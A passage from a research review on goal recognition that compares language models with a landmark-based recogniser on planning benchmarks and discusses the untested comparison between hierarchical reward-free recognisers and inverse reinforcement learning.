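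The problems came from four planning tasks: stacking blocks, a simple campus task, delivering packages and operating robots at a dock. There were 429 problems at each level of partial visibility and 163 with all actions visible. Problems had about 14 candidate goals on average. An answer counted as accurate if the correct goal was among those the model ranked highest. Precision also penalised the model for naming several goals.

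| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% visible | Accuracy, 50% visible | Accuracy, all visible | Precision, 10% visible | Precision, all visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 69% | 99% | 39% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% | 28% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% | 15% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% | 16% | 32% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 25% | 3% | 24% |

When few actions were visible, GPT-OSS was more accurate than the landmark method mainly because it named more goals, 4.9 on average compared with 1.3. When all actions were visible, it named only 1.3 on average and was nearly always right. GPT-4o hardly improved with more evidence, and its explanations often contradicted its probabilities. Qwen often gave no answer, so its low scores partly reflect a failure to complete the task in the required format.

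In the best result, a language model matched a specialised recogniser when it saw the whole plan. Stronger models are now available, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. But the problems came from one of the planner-generated collections, so the experiment does not test whether language models can recognise the goals of people with unusual habits.

### The missing comparison

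No published experiment appears to have directly compared a layered, reward-free recogniser, such as the AHMM, with inverse reinforcement learning or inverse planning on the same behaviour. Existing studies each make part of the comparison:

| What differs between the models | What they have in common | Study |
|---|---|---|
| One or two levels of policies | No reward function | Osentoski and colleagues |
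| With or without sub-policies | A reward function | Cundy and Filan |
| Cloned policies or inverse reinforcement learning | One level of policies | Elhadad and colleagues |
| With or without a reward function | Several levels of policies | None known |

Several other studies come close. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) added sequences of subgoals to inverse planning. For each of 22 jobs, its 29 participants saw eight paths of a warehouse worker, who collected items on the way to a destination, and inferred which combinations of items the worker had to deliver.

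The model's answers correlated at 0.97 with people's, compared with 0.64 for a version that considered each path separately and 0.50 and 0.27 for two simpler rules. In one job, every path passed through item 5, often with a detour. People and the full model inferred that the worker had to collect only that item, while the alternatives produced more combinations than necessary. This is good evidence that people look for subgoals that explain several paths at once, but none of the alternatives was a learned policy hierarchy.

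Sheng and colleagues tested their model on a simulated agent that becomes more likely to abandon its goal each time it meets a barrier. After two barriers, the probability of giving up is 0.3. Their model predicted the agent's behaviour better than four alternatives, but all five methods assumed a reward function. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) compares a model built from recurring patterns of behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning on recordings of mice in a maze. The paper scores the inferred reward maps but does not measure how well each method recognises the mouse's behaviour at several levels.

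A direct test would give both kinds of recogniser the same recordings and the same levels of policies, and measure how often each identifies the current sub-policy and the final goal. The recordings of people moving boxes that Seo and Unhelkar used would be a good starting point because they are labelled with people's intentions. The test should also include a change absent from the training recordings, such as a blocked route, because a reward function is most likely to help in that situation.
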